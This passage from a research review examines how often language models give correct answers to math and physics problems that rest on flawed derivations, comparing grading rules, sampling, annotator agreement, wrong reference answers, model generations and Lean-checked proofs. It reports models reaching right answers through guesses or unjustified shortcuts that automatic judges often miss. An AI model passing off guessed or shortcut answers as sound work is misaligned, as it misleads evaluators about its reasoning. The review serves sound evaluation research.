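*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* reports a much lower figure. The researchers wrote 150 new problems that require coordinating several conditions and collected 2,100 solutions from fourteen models. Of these, 996 had correct answers. The researchers scored the reasoning in each solution from 0 to 10 and classed a correct answer with a score of 3 or less as a lucky guess. By this measure, 66 of the correct answers (6.6%) were lucky guesses.

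The 66 came from automated grading, not a human count. Gemini 3 Pro compared each solution with a short, human-written list of necessary steps and labelled every step in the solution valid or invalid. A formula then converted the labels into a score, starting with ten times the fraction of valid steps. It deducts up to 3 points if the number of steps differs from the reference and up to 5 points for the first error, with larger deductions for earlier errors.

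The deduction for length reaches its maximum when a solution has about one and a half times as many steps as the reference. Suppose the reference has five steps and a model writes ten, with only the first invalid. The solution starts with 9 points and loses 3 for length and 5 for the early error, leaving 1. It counts as a lucky guess even if the error was harmless. If the only error comes late instead, the solution can score well above 3 and not be counted, even when that error invalidates the argument. The 6.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of correct answers that rest on flawed derivations, and it could be too high or too low.

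The three human annotators only helped validate the automatic scores. They gave points for covering the expected steps and for a correct final answer, and deducted up to one point each for repetition, early errors and lack of rigour. Their scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the automatic ones. A version of the judge that saw the reference answer but not the list of steps agreed better with the annotators (weighted kappa of 0.61 against 0.44). The researchers suspect that it was more likely to accept valid arguments that took a different route.

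Human annotators found a higher rate in college-level science and mathematics. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected several models' responses to 2,500 problems, and 17.0% of the responses had a correct answer but a flawed derivation. The rate among correct answers must be higher, because the 17.0% is a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers.

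## Why the studies report different shares

Human readers have found flawed derivations behind anywhere from 3.4% to 100% of correct answers. Some of that range comes from differences in the problems and models. But two careful studies of the same model on the same problems could still report very different shares, because researchers disagree about what counts as a flaw and choose which solutions to check in different ways.

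### One solution under different rules

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. A model computes the sums of the first one, two and three odd numbers, which are 1, 4 and 9. It extends the pattern to n² for the first n odd numbers without proving it, and answers 2,500.

The answer is right and the solution states nothing false, but it doesn't justify extending the pattern beyond the first three cases. The values 1, 4 and 9 also fit n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), which would give 113,044 for n = 50. A one-line proof would pair 1 with 99, 3 with 97 and so on, making 25 pairs that each add up to 100.

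This solution is sound if graders look for false statements. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or a step the solver would have to undo, and the solution has neither. Yeadon and colleagues looked for the first step that "commits to a false claim". Under their instructions, an omitted proof is not an error merely because the justification is incomplete.

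Most of the other grading rules would fail a solution that generalises from a few cases without proof. Lewkowycz and colleagues counted reasoning that was "incomplete or incorrect". Zheng and colleagues list missing "necessary justifications" as an error, and Wang and colleagues list a leap to the answer "without adequate justification". Ren and colleagues call it a hack when a "general conclusion is inferred from a few observed cases". *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* would class the solution as an inductive overgeneralisation, and MathOlympiadEval had a category for guessing. Mao and colleagues would presumably reject it too. They looked for "objective mistakes", which sounds like a rule against false statements only, but they rejected a GPT-4 solution that generalised from five cases.

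The model's wording could also change the verdict. If it had written that the sum of the first n odd numbers is known to be n², it would have done less mathematics than before but had a better chance of passing some of the rules. A ProcessBench annotator might well have accepted the statement as a standard fact. Ren and colleagues would still call it a hack, because the formula is what the solution should derive.

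False-statement rules can also be the stricter ones, though. One problem in the study by Wang and colleagues defines the superfactorial of n as a tower of powers containing n! copies of n!, and asks for the last digit of the superfactorial of 4, which is a tower of 24 copies of 24. The model first writes three copies and then four, but its argument works for any tower with at least two, because an even power of a number ending in 4 always ends in 6. DeepMind's raters and the Durham University physicists who worked with Yeadon should flag the wrong tower. The solution looks clean under Ren and colleagues' definition, because the model does the reasoning about last digits that the problem seems meant to test. Wang and colleagues let annotators disregard minor errors that don't affect the answer, yet they present this solution as an example of a conceptual error.

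### The human counts side by side

In the table, "yes" in the reference column marks the studies known to have given annotators a worked solution.

| Study | Problems | Models | Solutions read | Annotators | Reference solution | What counts as a flaw | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GSM8K | LaMDA | 50 random correct answers | The researchers | – | Right answer by coincidence | 4% |
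| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K | Ten systems based on one 70B model | 200 correct answers per system, each picked from 96 attempts | Two hired raters per solution | Yes | False step, or one to be undone | 3.4% to 19.8% |
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | MATH | Minerva 62B | One attempt at each of 100 problems, 20 per level | The researchers | – | Incorrect or incomplete reasoning | 8% |
| Mao and colleagues | CHAMP | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, PaLM 2 Medium | Two per problem, with right and wrong answers | The researchers | Yes, their own | Objective mistake | About 67%, or 43% with hints |
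| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH | Twelve open-weight models | Half right and half wrong answers, spread over the models | Three to five experts per solution | Yes | False step or missing justification | 3.5%, 18.8%, 32.2%, 51.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | MATH, AIME, Omni-MATH | Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Math | Mostly a reward model's choice from up to 256 attempts | Human annotators | – | Four classes of flaw, minor errors excused | 16.0% (smallest Qwen model, AIME) |
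| Mang and colleagues | MATH, AIME, AMC, OlympiadBench | Two versions of Qwen3-4B | Four attempts per question | Four PhD students | – | Six patterns, or "Other" | 14% to 53%, by benchmark |
| *Right Is Not Enough* | Contest problems with an answer | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | One per problem | Graduate students with contest experience | Yes | Any step that does not follow | 50.4% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | IMO shortlist | Five reasoning models | Solutions to problems with a final answer | Olympiad medallists and people with PhD-level training | – | Anything short of a fully correct solution | 85.7% to 100% |
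| Dekoninck and colleagues | Four 2025 contests | Six reasoning models | Correct answers only, with new attempts where necessary | 13 judges with IMO-level experience | – | Proof worth less than 5 points out of 7 | 8–9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 30–33% (o3) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | HLE physics | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | One per question | Physicists and language models | Answer only | False claim | 15.6% |
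| Ren and colleagues | HLE and IMO-Bench mathematics | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | About half flagged beforehand by an automatic judge | One expert per solution | – | Shortcut at an essential step | 45.9% of all solutions |

Similar figures in the last column can measure different things. Yeadon and colleagues' 15.6% and Wang and colleagues' 16.0% are nearly equal, but the first includes harmless false claims and leaves out missing proofs, while the second does roughly the reverse. If the two groups had read the same solutions, they could have flagged mostly different ones.

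### What sampling does to the share

How much hard problems count depends on how a study chooses solutions. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times, always with a sound derivation, and the hard one right once, with a flawed derivation. One of its ten correct answers therefore rests on a flawed derivation, a share of 10%. If researchers instead take one correct answer per problem, retrying until they get one, the share is 50%. Both figures are valid, but the first describes a correct answer drawn at random from the model's output, while the second gives every problem the same weight.

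Mang and colleagues read all four attempts at each question, which is close to the first method. Dekoninck and colleagues generated new solutions where a model had no correct one, which brings their figures closer to what the second method would give and probably raises them.

Pooling models has a similar effect. Suppose a strong model supplies 80 correct answers, 10% of them with flawed derivations, and a weak one supplies 20, 40% of them with flawed derivations. The pooled share is 16%. A study that takes equal numbers of correct answers from each model would report 25%. ProcessBench avoided drawing too many solutions from either the weakest or the strongest models, so its shares depend on the mix of models as well as on the problems.

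Choosing one solution from many attempts can raise or lower the share. A reward model that gives sound reasoning higher scores will lower it, as in the DeepMind study. The share rises when rare successes are selected, as with the Minerva solutions that were each the only correct one in 256 attempts. Shares measured on single attempts are closest to what someone would see by asking a model a question once. Wang and colleagues' best-of-256 figures depend on the reward model as well as the model that wrote the solutions, so another reward model could have produced different shares.

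The way some studies select solutions raises or lowers the share of flawed derivations they report. Ren and colleagues' expert pool contains extra solutions that looked suspicious, which inflates its raw percentage. ProcessBench discarded solutions on which its annotators could not agree, which probably lowers its shares.

The choice of questions can affect the share of correct answers that rest on flawed derivations. Yeadon and colleagues started with 228 physics questions from HLE and kept the 178 without images. They then dropped the multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely, leaving 144, and the questions that tested recall rather than reasoning, leaving 99. Each of the last two cuts plausibly lowered the flawed share, because a model can answer a multiple-choice or recall question correctly without deriving anything. CHAMP, by contrast, kept its 42 yes/no questions,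 where a blind guess is right half the time.

The prompt affects how many flaws a reader can find in a solution. Under the Durham prompt, models had to number their steps, perform one operation per step and show every unit conversion. Solutions written this way have fewer gaps but more statements that could be false. Terse solutions have more gaps and fewer such statements. For example, the Llama solution that describes seven steps without writing down a formula clearly fails Wang and colleagues' rule but might pass a rule against false statements.

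Finally, some annotators read only solutions with correct answers, while others also read solutions with wrong answers. The second group may search harder because they keep finding mistakes, whereas the first might find one in every ten solutions. None of these studies tested this by giving both groups the same correct-answer solutions.

### How well annotators agree

The Durham study has some of the most detailed evidence on annotation, although its subject is physics. In its pilot, annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error, and 43.4% on the exact step, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps count as a match. They disagreed most over how to treat approaches that a model tried and then dropped, so the researchers wrote a rule for those before the main study.

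The pilot annotators also rated each solution's coherence and named the type of error. They gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of cases, and about three quarters of the errors they labeled fell into two categories. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions. Breakdowns of flaws by type in other studies deserve similar caution unless the researchers report how often two people chose the same type.

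In the main study, physicists returned 204 annotations covering 198 solutions, so most of these solutions had only one physicist reader. Some belonged to questions that the researchers later excluded. The second opinion came from a debate between language models. For 79.3% of the solutions that both had labelled, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the solution contained an error. If both found errors at the rate in the final labels (107 of 237 solutions), kappa would be about 0.58.

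That overall figure probably overstates agreement on solutions with correct answers. A wrong final answer shows that a solution has an error, even if the reader can't find it, and 83 of the 107 solutions with errors have wrong answers. If the two sides agreed on all 83, they would agree on only about 68% of the solutions with correct answers. The real figure is presumably between 68% and 79%. DeepMind's raters agreed more often on correct answers, but with a kappa of only 0.34.

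The final labels show the same difficulty. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers (67%), but for only 26 of the other 213 solutions (12%). Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 were flawed, or 15.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 22%. Counting only the eight undisputed solutions as flawed would lower the share to 5%. That is probably too low, because in some of the 16 disputed cases both sides may have seen an error and disagreed only about where it first appeared.

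Yeadon and colleagues also sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution. Eight occurred in an approach that the model dropped or in a passage that it later repaired. Seven were false side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that could not change the requested answer. The other two undermined the argument. In one of these, the model had to find how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. It claimed that the non-zero values come in identical pairs and counted three, including zero. The two non-zero values are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

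These categories can be used to test how much the rule for counting flaws matters, with the same solutions and readers in each case. Forgiving errors in dropped or repaired passages lowers the flawed share from 15.6% to 10.4%, and counting only errors that undermine the argument lowers it to 1.3%. Also counting missing proofs would raise the share, but nobody labelled them.

Annotators can agree much more closely on simpler tasks. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to four kinds of task: sorting words, tracking swapped objects, logical deduction and multi-step arithmetic. At least three people without special expertise read each solution. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for any number of raters. It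 ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them are hard to dispute. In one solution, the model sorts four words, leaves out "hypochlorite" when it combines the partial lists, and then includes it in the right place in the final answer. Any reader can see the omission. The sample also favoured agreement, since 255 of the 300 solutions for each task had wrong final answers. The near-perfect agreement figures are therefore little evidence of how reliably people can judge a correct answer to an olympiad problem.

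A high share of flawed derivations need not come from unreliable annotators. On logical deduction, annotators found mistakes in 294 of the 300 solutions. Only 255 of the 300 had wrong answers, so at least 39 of the 45 with correct answers (87%) contained mistakes. The same subtraction gives at least 11 of 45 for word sorting and at least 5 of 45 for tracking objects.

The subtraction doesn't work for arithmetic, because annotators found mistakes in only 238 solutions although 255 had wrong answers. At least 17 solutions therefore had a wrong answer and no marked mistake. Tyen and colleagues graded the answers by exact match, so some may have been marked wrong only because of their format. Where format was not the cause, the annotators missed the same errors. Agreement on this task was 0.984, but even near-perfect agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

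### Checking the flags of an automatic evaluator

Reading every solution by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers may have a language model flag the flawed ones instead. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) includes a manual check of such flags. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, judged each step of solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers then examined the first flagged step in each of 90 flagged solutions with correct final answers. The solutions came from MATH, OlympiadBench and a third source, listed as AMC in one part of the paper and as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in another.

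The flagged step contained a real error in 40 of the 90 solutions (44.4%). The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 34% to 55%. The model corrected eight of the 40 errors later in the solution and did not correct the other 32.

One uncorrected error is in a problem about two circles that both touch the coordinate axes at the origin. The task is to find the slope of the line through their two intersection points. The model solves the equations and finds both points, then rejects the origin as an intersection. Its final answer is still correct, although finding the slope requires both points.

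Of the 50 false alarms, 21 occurred because the evaluator flagged correct reasoning. In another 17, it flagged a plan or a restatement of the problem, which contains no reasoning that could be wrong. The remaining 12 came from how the text was split into steps. In one solution, a step ran two equations together, so that log(sin θ) = ½ and log(sin θ) = 1 read like a single false statement. A model also split the solutions in ProcessBench, but the human annotators there were probably better at telling bad splits from real errors.

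If an evaluator with this record flagged 40 out of 100 correct answers, only about 18 flags would point to real errors. The flawed share could still be above 18%, because the researchers did not look for errors in solutions without a flag, or after the first flagged step. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* therefore estimates how often this evaluator's flags are right, but not how often Llama's correct answers rest on flawed derivations. The result also applies to one small model, and other evaluators may be more or less accurate.

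### When the reference answer is wrong

Wrong reference answers, which Yeadon and colleagues found for 16 of 99 HLE physics questions, also distort the flawed share.

Errors in a benchmark's reference answers can raise the share of correct answers reported to have flawed derivations. Suppose 16 of a benchmark's 100 reference answers are wrong. On the other 84 questions, a model gives 60 correct answers, 9 of them with flawed derivations. On the 16 faulty questions, it soundly derives the true answer ten times and gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark three times. With corrected reference answers, 9 of its 70 correct answers have flawed derivations, or 13%. With the faulty ones, the ten sound solutions are marked wrong and the three wrong answers, whose derivations are flawed, are marked correct, so the share is 12 of 63, or 19%.

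That assumes readers notice the flaws in the three unsound solutions. If they trust a faulty reference solution, they may accept all three, which would make the share 9 of 63, or 14%. Wrong reference answers can therefore raise the measured share or hide flaws, depending partly on how independently the annotators work. Even a correct reference answer can mislead a reader. Yeadon and colleagues warn that seeing the answer while preparing the final labels could have made subtle errors in correct-answer solutions easier to miss.

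Before labelling, researchers in one study corrected the reference answers to 14 of the 79 questions in the final study. They also removed 11 questions during labelling, some because no single answer was right. One question about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a sound derivation could still get no credit.

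ProcessBench has the same problem to a lesser degree. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions whose final answers were wrong according to the benchmark but in which annotators found no error. These made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Some probably had wrong reference answers, and in others the annotators may have overlooked a mistake. The low rate suggests that wrong reference answers are much rarer in ProcessBench than in HLE physics, although annotators who could see the reference solution may also have accepted it too readily.

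The Durham rate of 16% shouldn't be applied to benchmarks other than HLE. HLE's question writers wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and a wrong reference answer makes a question look hard because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Grade-school problems weren't selected this way and are much easier to check.

Even with a correct reference answer, researchers have to decide how closely a model's final answer must match it. Yeadon and colleagues did not automatically accept 0.18 as a match for 0.175, since the rounding could hide a real difference. Under Ren and colleagues' 5% tolerance, 0.18 would count as correct, and so would some answers that come from a small mistake in the derivation.

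## Difficulty and model generation

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of the differences between studies, because the same people read every solution under the same rule. They clearly show that a larger share of correct answers rest on flawed derivations when the problems are harder. It is harder to tell whether this share is smaller for newer models, partly because newer models also get correct answers on harder problems, where flawed derivations are more common.

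### Difficulty within one study

In nearly every study that covered several levels of difficulty, the share of correct answers with flawed derivations was larger at the harder levels. Lewkowycz and colleagues found this within MATH, and Zheng and colleagues found it across four benchmarks, where the share rose from 3.5% to 51.8%. Wang and colleagues, Mang and colleagues, and Dekoninck and colleagues found the same pattern. The one exception is in the labels that Mang and colleagues collected, where the share was slightly larger on AMC than on the harder AIME, but the difference is well within chance.

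Errors also concentrate on hard problems in proof tasks, where there is no final answer to guess. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times. A language model checked the 1,395 proofs, and two of the researchers confirmed errors in 26. In Thomas Heath's standard English translation, the proofs average 314 words overall and 755 words for the propositions that Opus got wrong.

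### Longer solutions

Solution length explains little of the rise, as a simple calculation confirms. If each of n steps independently has a chance e of containing a flaw, then:

chance of at least one flaw = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step had a 2% chance of containing an error, about 10% of five-step solutions and 17% of nine-step solutions would contain at least one. The average solution in each part of ProcessBench has between five and nine steps, so length alone would less than double the flawed share, but it actually rose about fifteenfold.

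Matching the published shares of correct answers with flawed derivations would require a flaw rate per step of about 0.7% on GSM8K, 3.4% on MATH, 4.4% on OlympiadBench and 9.4% on Omni-MATH. At the GSM8K rate, a solution would need more than 100 steps to reach the Omni-MATH share. Flaws are probably not independent, since a model that misreads a problem tends to repeat the mistake in later steps. But if flaws cluster in a few bad solutions, extra steps matter even less.

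The position of the errors is also evidence against length as the cause. If it were, the extra errors should fall in the late steps that only long solutions have. But Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH come between the second and sixth steps, although most of those solutions also have wrong final answers.

### Hard problems with guessable answers

A better explanation is that models can't solve many of the hard problems but still sometimes reach the right answer, so lucky answers make up a larger share of the correct ones. Suppose guesses succeed 5% of the time, as in one of the CHAMP calculations. Flawed derivations then account for under 1% of correct answers for a model that soundly solves 90% of the problems, 5% for one that solves half, and 49% for one that solves only 5%.

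CHAMP provides the most direct evidence for this, because hints lowered the share of correct answers with flawed derivations while the problems, reference answers and annotators stayed the same. The hints may also have prompted models to write down justifications they would otherwise have left out.

Benchmarks also differ in how easy their answers are to guess. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 42% of solutions to HLE mathematics questions but only 16% of those to PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is among the hardest they used. They suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to search for than PHYBench's formulas. Part of the gap comes from the subject, since the rate for HLE's physics questions was 27%.

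Some answers are easier to guess than their format implies, because a model can use the numbers in a problem to narrow the options without deriving anything. Mang and colleagues made their small Qwen model answer AIME problems without any reasoning. One problem concerns a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13, and the answer is 468. Of the 13 guesses that the paper prints for it, 12 are multiples of 13, including the correct one. AIME allows a thousand answers, but only 76 of the numbers from 1 to 999 are multiples of 13.

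One of the two badly flawed solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found behind correct answers had even better odds of being right by chance. The question concerned a physical model of a violin and asked, among other things, whether fitting a mute to the bridge raises or lowers a certain parameter, which was a resonance frequency. The reasoning in the solution was that an *amplitude* goes down, which is irrelevant, but the answer was still correct because the added mass lowers the frequency too.

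### Stricter expectations of proof

Olympiad problems also need more justification than grade-school sums, so readers who apply the same standard to both may reject more olympiad solutions. Nobody has measured how much of the rise this explains. That would take a study that labels false statements and missing arguments separately at every level. The Euclid proofs suggest that strictness doesn't explain all of it, because the judge was told to accept terse but supported steps and the errors were still mostly in propositions with long proofs.

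The evidence best supports the combination of unsolved problems and guessable answers as the explanation. Length contributes a little. Strict grading probably contributes more than length on olympiad problems, since many of the published examples omit an argument rather than state something false.

### Newer models and a harder mix of problems

A newer model can have a larger flawed share than an older one even if it is better at every level of difficulty. Here is an invented example, with the number of flawed solutions among the correct answers:

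| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 1 of 50 (2%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |
| Hard problems | 2 of 4 (50%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All problems | 3 of 54 (5.6%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

The overall share nearly doubles because a third of the newer model's correct answers are to hard problems, compared with 4 of 54 for the older one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Giving both models the same problems doesn't prevent it, because the flawed share counts only the problems each model answered correctly.

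One remedy is to compare the models on the same mix of easy and hard answers. With the older model's mix, the newer model would have a flawed share of 2.2% and the older one 5.6%. With the newer model's mix, the shares would be 10% for the newer model and 18% for the older one. Another remedy is to compare solution accuracy, which counts every problem. If the test had 60 easy and 40 hard problems, the older model would have solved 51 of the 100 soundly and the newer one 81.

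In the data from Ren and colleagues, shortcuts make up a slightly larger share of correct answers for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.5 gave a correct answer without a flagged shortcut on 38.0% of the problems, compared with 15.8% for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on both measures, giving correct, unflagged answers on 26.0% of the problems, compared with 33.1% for Opus 4.7.

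### Which comparisons between generations hold up

A fair comparison needs the same problems and the same rule for both models. It should also measure the share among correct answers and allow for the mix of problems. No published comparison does all of this with human readers and a representative set of problems. These come closest:

| Older and newer model | Study | Who judged | Measured among correct answers | Newer model's share |
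|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, GPT-5-thinking | Mang and colleagues | People | Yes | Lower |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | Zheng and colleagues | People | Yes, on different samples of problems | No notable difference |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 | Ren and colleagues | Three models | Yes | Lower |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, V4-Pro | Ren and colleagues | Three models | Yes | Lower, within chance |
| GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | Ren and colleagues | One model | No, all solutions | Lower |
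| Gemini 2.5, 3, 3.1 Pro | Ren and colleagues | One model | No, all solutions | Lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 | Ren and colleagues | One model | No, all solutions | Higher |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5.1 | Li and colleagues | One model, with people checking some Opus proofs | No, all proofs | Lower |

The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking is the best of these, despite its 32 hand-picked questions. The models answered 25 and 29 of them correctly, so they must have at least 22 correct answers in common. At least 9 of o4-mini's 12 flawed solutions are therefore on those shared questions, where GPT-5-thinking has at most 4. A different mix of problems can't explain the improvement, but o4-mini's small size or terse answers might. The small Qwen model is older still, but it can't be used for comparison because Mang and colleagues chose questions on which all its correct answers were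 flawed.

All three judges on the panel evaluated GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.2, which was one of the judges. Shortcuts made up 44% of GPT-4.1's correct answers and 21% of GPT-5.5's, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. The mix of problems puts GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, since it solved almost five times as many, so the real improvement is probably larger. But GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and GPT-5.2 had already reached about the same share as GPT-5.5. The share of shortcuts may have fallen with the move to reasoning models and changed little since.

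The two DeepSeek models also faced the full panel. Their shares, 28.8% and 23.9%, correspond to roughly 15 of 52 and 28 of 117 correct answers, too few to tell the models apart. V4-Pro produced no response on 22.7% of the problems, probably among the harder ones.

Differences between models of the same age can be larger than any of these changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both date from the first half of 2025, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3's correct answers lacked a valid proof more than three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A trend line through one model per year would therefore depend heavily on the choice of models.

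Overall, newer models guess less and solve more problems with sound derivations, though Claude Opus 4.8 is a clear exception. There is much weaker evidence that a correct answer is now more likely to rest on a sound derivation, and most of that evidence comes from automatic judges.

### The models of late 2026

We found no human step-by-step count of how often GPT-6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 or their successors reach correct answers through flawed derivations. The newest models with a count done partly by humans are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that count covers physics.

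The closest evidence on newer models comes from proofs. Li and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each prove Euclid's 465 propositions once, and the automatic judge found no errors in the 930 proofs. It had flagged 8 to 11 proofs in each run by Opus 4.6, so the drop to zero is very unlikely to be due to chance. The mix of problems can't distort the comparison either, because every model had to prove every proposition.

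The zero still depends on the judge, which counted each proof as valid unless it had a defect on a short list. People reviewed only Opus proofs, namely the 29 that the judge had flagged and a random 18 that took a different route from Euclid's. Three of the 29 flags were mistaken because the judge had marked down proofs about square numbers for leaving out cubes, which Heath's text also covers but the propositions don't mention. The *Elements* is also a poor stand-in for a contest, since its proofs have been in print for centuries and each proposition states what to prove.

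In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems of the 2026 IMO. A complete argument earned 7 points, and an argument that left an essential step unproved earned none. Other models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The test was demanding, but a perfect record on six problems is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 46%.

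For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts also re-examined answers from Fable 5 and sorted reported errors into faults of the benchmark, the grader and the model. This tests whether the scores are right, not whether correct answers have sound derivations.

Automatic judges could fill the gap if they were reliable on such solutions. GPT-5 was 90.8% accurate at judging proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' corpus, about as accurate as people, but many of those proofs fail in obvious ways. Flaws behind correct answers are harder to catch. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models, including Fable 5, to look for errors in their physics solutions. On average, the models caught only about half of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers. Giving them the reference answer didn't help with those 24, although it helped a great deal when the solution's answer was wrong.

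Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Yeadon and colleagues scored each judge by averaging the fraction of flawed solutions it caught and the fraction of sound ones it passed. Fable 5 scored 0.844 without the reference answers. A program that only compared final answers with the reference would have scored 0.888, yet missed all 24 flawed solutions with correct final answers.

### What machine-checked proofs settle

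Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, so nobody needs to measure whether readers agree that the steps are valid. A model has to write both the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language.

Current systems can produce complete derivations for very hard competition problems. The system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) proved all 672 problems in the Lean part of PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam undergraduate competition, and formal versions of all six 2026 IMO problems. These results don't show how often a model's ordinary written answers include a complete derivation.

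Answer-only benchmarks pose an extra difficulty because they supply no formal statement. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves a problem in words, translates the problem and its answer into Lean, and then proves the result. The system obtained correct, Lean-checked answers to all 93 problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT contest.

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, even if that statement misrepresents the problem. A translation that drops a condition can make a wrong answer provable, and one that adds an impossible assumption can make any answer provable. The system therefore uses a language model to compare each statement with the original problem. When Leang and colleagues removed this comparison in a test on AIME 2026, 45.5% of the certified answers were wrong. The published rates correspond to 5 wrong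 answers out of 11, which is too few for a precise estimate but enough to show the danger of skipping the comparison.

A valid formal proof of a faithful statement does not show that the written solution beside it is sound. A model could justify the minimum of x + 4/x in words with a false rule and still prove it validly in Lean. Leang and colleagues noticed this kind of mismatch between explanation and formal proof on the IMO problems and added another language model to check for it.

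The certified solutions also differ from a model's first attempts. The smallest model in the study, K2-Horizon-7B, answered 80% of the AIME 2026 problems correctly by itself and needed an average of five rounds of correction to get a verified solution. Someone would have to read its first attempts to find out what share of them are flawed.

*LeanPRM* (2026) comes closer to checking written steps. It uses Lean to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 natural-language proofs, without human annotators. But four of its ten error classes describe failures of the formal version, such as when Lean's automation can't finish an argument. A step with one of those labels may be mathematically sound, so counting every labelled error as a flaw would overstate how often the reasoning is flawed.
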